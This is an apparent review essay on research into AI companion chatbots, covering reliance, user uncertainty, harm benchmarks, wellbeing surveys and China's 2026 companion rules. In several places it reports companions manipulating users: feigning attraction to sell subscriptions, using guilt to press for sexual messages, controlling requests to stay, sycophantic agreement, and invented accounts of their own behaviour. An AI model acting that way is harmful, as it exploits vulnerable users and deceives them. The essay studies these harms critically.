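In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They point out that Zhang's taxonomy describes the AI's behaviour, and they looked instead at how users relied on the AI and whether there was evidence of harm. They found signs of emotional reliance in 63.2% of 114 conversations, but observable relational harm in only 10.5%. The signs of reliance were often mild, such as treating the AI as a real companion or telling it about one's private life.

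Nguyen and colleagues define relational harm more broadly than Zhang does, as any bad outcome that arises from the relationship with the AI, so a user's anger at a chatbot can count. Most of the harm they found was of this personal kind or was dependence on the AI. They recorded only one case of harm to a user's wider social life, a divorce. One case is little evidence of relational harm in Zhang's sense, but chat transcripts are a poor source of evidence for it, since a user who has stopped seeing friends may never tell the chatbot.

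## Work and public views since the move to NTU

For their 2026 paper in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, Zhang and Xie interviewed 25 users about times when they had felt unsure about a chatbot they were close to. Users may tell an interviewer about effects on the rest of their lives that they might not mention to the chatbot.

### Uncertainty in relationships with AI

The interviews were audio calls lasting 45 minutes to two hours. The participants, 19 of them women, were aged 21 to 34. All spoke Chinese, but most lived outside Asia, with nine in Europe, five in North America and two in Australia. They had used chatbots for six months on average, and most described their relationship with the chatbot as romantic.

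Researchers who study human relationships usually treat uncertainty as doubt about a partner's feelings, one's own feelings or where the relationship is going. They assume that the partner has a mind. Zhang and Xie argue that users of AI companions can't take this for granted, and describe three kinds of uncertainty that result from this and from AI companions' unusual position in society.

Ontological uncertainty is doubt about what the AI is, including whether it can think or feel. It can also make users doubt their own feelings. One participant in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT wondered whether they were talking to an intelligent being or to their own reflection. The chatbots' tendency to agree with users made this uncertainty worse. Another participant was moved to tears by affectionate words despite knowing that they came from an algorithm.

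Structural uncertainty is doubt about the technology and the company that the relationship depends on. One man gave his Character.AI friend an injured leg, and the character later forgot the injury. Other participants found that an update had erased a companion's whole personality, or that a chatbot that used to join in sexual role-play now refused.

Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether such a relationship is acceptable and what its rules are. One participant wondered why they were chatting with ChatGPT when they had friends. Another was hurt when her AI partner, on a role-played date, chatted happily with a stranger of the opposite sex. She thought a partner should be loyal, but admitted that her instructions to the AI had been vague.

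The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A company can warn users before an update, but it can't settle whether it is shameful to love a chatbot. However, the structural category seems too broad. When a character forgets its injury, the user is disappointed but has little doubt about what happened. In another example, an AI girlfriend told a participant after only a few sentences that it was attracted to them, and the participant had no doubt that it was trying to sell them a subscription.

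Participants coped in four ways. Many looked for information, either from the chatbot or from other users. When a reply surprised her, the woman with the disloyal AI partner asked the chatbot why it had given that reply and how to fix it, then adjusted her instructions. This can work, though chatbots sometimes invent explanations of their own behaviour. Other participants avoided topics that led to refusals or bad advice. One stopped asking whether to quit their job because the chatbot never seemed to understand the problem.

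Some changed their expectations instead. One woman had refused to correct her companion's replies because doing so would stop the relationship from feeling authentic, but she enjoyed it more once she thought of the companion as an AI rather than a living being. Another decided that her boyfriend could give her practical support and the AI emotional support. The last resort was to leave. One woman gave up on a shy male friend she had created on the Chinese app Xingye after the character became more and more flirtatious against her wishes.

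The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Zhang and Xie steered participants towards moments of uncertainty, discomfort or confusion, which helps explain why they found many. They also kept rare themes that seemed important. Both researchers coded the first five transcripts, then Xie coded the other 20. They chose not to measure how closely their coding agreed, which is common in this style of research but makes the categories harder to check than those in the Replika taxonomy. In their discussion, they also generalise about how users saw Replika, although only one participant used it.

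Zhang and Xie recommend that companies let users see and edit what a companion remembers, warn them about major updates and let them opt out where possible. They also want chatbots to explain what a reply is based on, such as an earlier conversation. That could reduce ontological uncertainty, but some participants liked a little mystery, and one called uncertainty "a small good thing". The case for warnings is stronger, because several of the worst experiences began with a change the user had not chosen.

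### Detecting and auditing harm

Zhang's larger Google award supports work on finding such problems before they hurt anyone. According to Nanyang Technological University, her team will develop a framework for classifying and assessing harms such as dependency, manipulation and isolation, along with open datasets and audit protocols (set procedures for checking a system). Companies could use these in design reviews, and regulators could use them to write standards.

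Open datasets would be especially useful because Google is paying for the work. Other researchers could check the team's labels and run the same tests on Google's chatbots.

The CompanionHarm benchmark, from August 2026, fits this plan and may well be part of it, since Zhang and Lee worked on both. It covers real conversations, which contain behaviour that a test designer would never think of. *CompanionSafe*, which cites CompanionHarm, uses invented users, characters and scenarios, so developers can test a new model in the same situations as an old one.

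Either kind of benchmark needs to cover more than single messages. A companion that asks a user once to stay and chat is probably harmless, but one that asks every time they mention seeing friends may be controlling. *CompanionSafe* found that risk rose as chats got longer. It also introduced CompanionGuard, a safety filter trained to find the point at which a conversation goes wrong.

Current language models still seem to struggle with this kind of detection. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a separate group tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit. They were weak at recognising manipulation and often flagged harmless chats. A filter with both faults would interrupt people needlessly and miss some of the behaviour that matters most. GPT-4o probably also flagged too much when it labelled the excerpts for Zhang's taxonomy.

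Under the *AICompanionBench* prompt, a model labels a conversation safe or unsafe, chooses one category and rates the danger from 1 to 7. The eight harmful categories closely resemble ones in Zhang's taxonomy but omit disregard, which was common in her data. Choosing only one category is also awkward when a conversation fits two. A companion that uses guilt to press someone for sexual messages is both manipulative and sexually inappropriate, so two sensible judges could choose different categories.

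Dependency and isolation will be even harder to audit, because they are affected by what happens in a user's life outside the chat. Auditors would need something like repeated surveys of the same users, as well as transcripts.

### Social skills and loneliness

In ASEM InfoBoard's *AIB Podcast Episode 5* in August 2026, Zhang said AI companions might weaken people's "social muscles", but added that there is not yet strong long-term evidence of widespread damage.

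Her argument builds on the concern about constant agreement raised in the taxonomy paper. Someone who turns to an AI companion because it is easier than other people gets less practice at handling conflict, and may start to expect people to be just as patient and available. Zhang worries most about teenagers, who are still working out what to expect from relationships.

Her caution seems right. The argument depends on time with an AI companion replacing time with people, but it could instead replace watching television or lying awake. Some people also use chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, which might make them more willing to have one.

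She was less careful about her own taxonomy. She said that much of the harm was relational rather than simply inaccurate or toxic content, but her counts had more cases of harassment and violence than of relational transgression.

Zhang said that AI companions "did not create loneliness, they just monetised it". Loneliness does seem to have come first, as users had told her that they turned to AI after abusive relationships or because the people around them showed no empathy. But companions could still make lonely people lonelier, which matters more for policy than who was lonely to begin with.

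In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Yutong Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. They combined questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging into a single measure of wellbeing. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Wellbeing was also lower when the team identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from the donated chats. This consistency is reassuring because the measures classified different people as companionship users. For example, 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such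 as "friend" or "romantic partner".

In this survey, people with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which fits Renwen Zhang's view that loneliness drives demand. But using chatbots this way did not seem to make up for having few close contacts.

However, the survey can't show that companions lower anyone's wellbeing. Yutong Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The coefficient was also less than half as large, at −0.22, in a model that included the size of people's social networks. Isolation could explain part of the difference, but that model left out how intensively people used chatbots, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

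In the survey responses, more intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. But among people who named companionship as their main purpose, wellbeing was about the same however intensively they used chatbots, so the gap between them and other users was widest among heavy users. Those who disclosed more to their companions had lower wellbeing. Neither pattern was clear when the team instead identified companionship from people's descriptions.

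The survey did not measure social skills, so none of this tests the worry about them. A study would be much more informative if it followed new users for a year or more and recorded how they got on with friends and handled arguments.

### Regulation and China's 2026 rules

Zhang doubts that regulation alone can solve the problem, because it may not address why people want AI companions. In the podcast, she said the central question was probably how society could give people the time and space to feel heard, rather than whether to ban companions. She also warned that regulation could have unintended effects, citing news reports she had seen that teenagers in Australia without access to social media were turning to AI companions. She found it hard to say whether this was good or bad.

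On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. From 15 July, the rules prohibited providers from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. They also required providers to give notice before ending a service, let users copy their data and handle appeals.

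On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba removed the companion features from Doubao and Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbots, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, though it is unclear how many had a companion. ByteDance gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, and planned to delete the originals on 15 October.

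One user, Chen, had based a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past. After the shutdown, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version of him on a different platform, but neither felt the same. Her case supports both the regulators and Zhang, because she had the kind of dependence the rules were meant to prevent and looked for a replacement when the companion disappeared.

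Zhang also studied the reaction more widely as part of a team led by Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University. For *When AI Companions Disappear*, the team analysed 89 posts on the Chinese social media platform RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts in case their companions came back. Others moved chat histories and character descriptions to another service, or tried to rebuild the companion on their own computers. Some cancelled subscriptions or said goodbye.

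Users who moved their records did not always get their companion back. One said the new version behaved so differently that it felt like losing their lover a second time, but another felt that theirs had returned. Moving also left users dependent on a new company that could make the same decision. Zhang and Xie described this structural uncertainty, but here it affected users of several services at once.

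The rules did not require every companion to shut down, and other services continued with changes, so it is not clear that the rules backfired. Users disagreed about who was to blame. One pointed out that Maoxiang was still running and suspected ByteDance of using the rules as an excuse to push people towards it. Another replied that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was more for role-play. The posts are not enough to establish who was right, and Yuan's team does not claim that the rules caused any particular shutdown.

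Apart from Zhang's co-authorship, the study has other limits as a test of her views. People who didn't mind and simply closed the app probably didn't post about it. Of the 120 posts the team selected, 31 disappeared before it could collect the discussions, including 14 of the 34 from after the shutdown. Data collection ended on 10 August, less than four weeks after the rules took effect, and the team didn't measure whether users became lonelier or saw more of their friends.

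China's experience therefore supports Zhang's claim that demand can outlast a restriction, at least for a few weeks and among people who were already attached. It doesn't show whether the rules will stop other people from becoming dependent, which may be their main benefit.

Zhang proposes that people from different regions and with different stakes meet to negotiate the trade-offs. Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of DataEthics.eu who was on the same podcast, said this model had already been tried in internet governance and that big technology companies had "colonised" it. The objection is serious because users who lose a companion have far less money and are far less organised than the company that removed it. Zhang did not answer it before the podcast ended.

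Users could have brought practical requests to such a negotiation. On RedNote, they asked for longer notice, complete copies of their chats, a way to appeal and stronger protection for minors. One said identity checks or a reasonable fee would have been acceptable if people could keep their existing companions.
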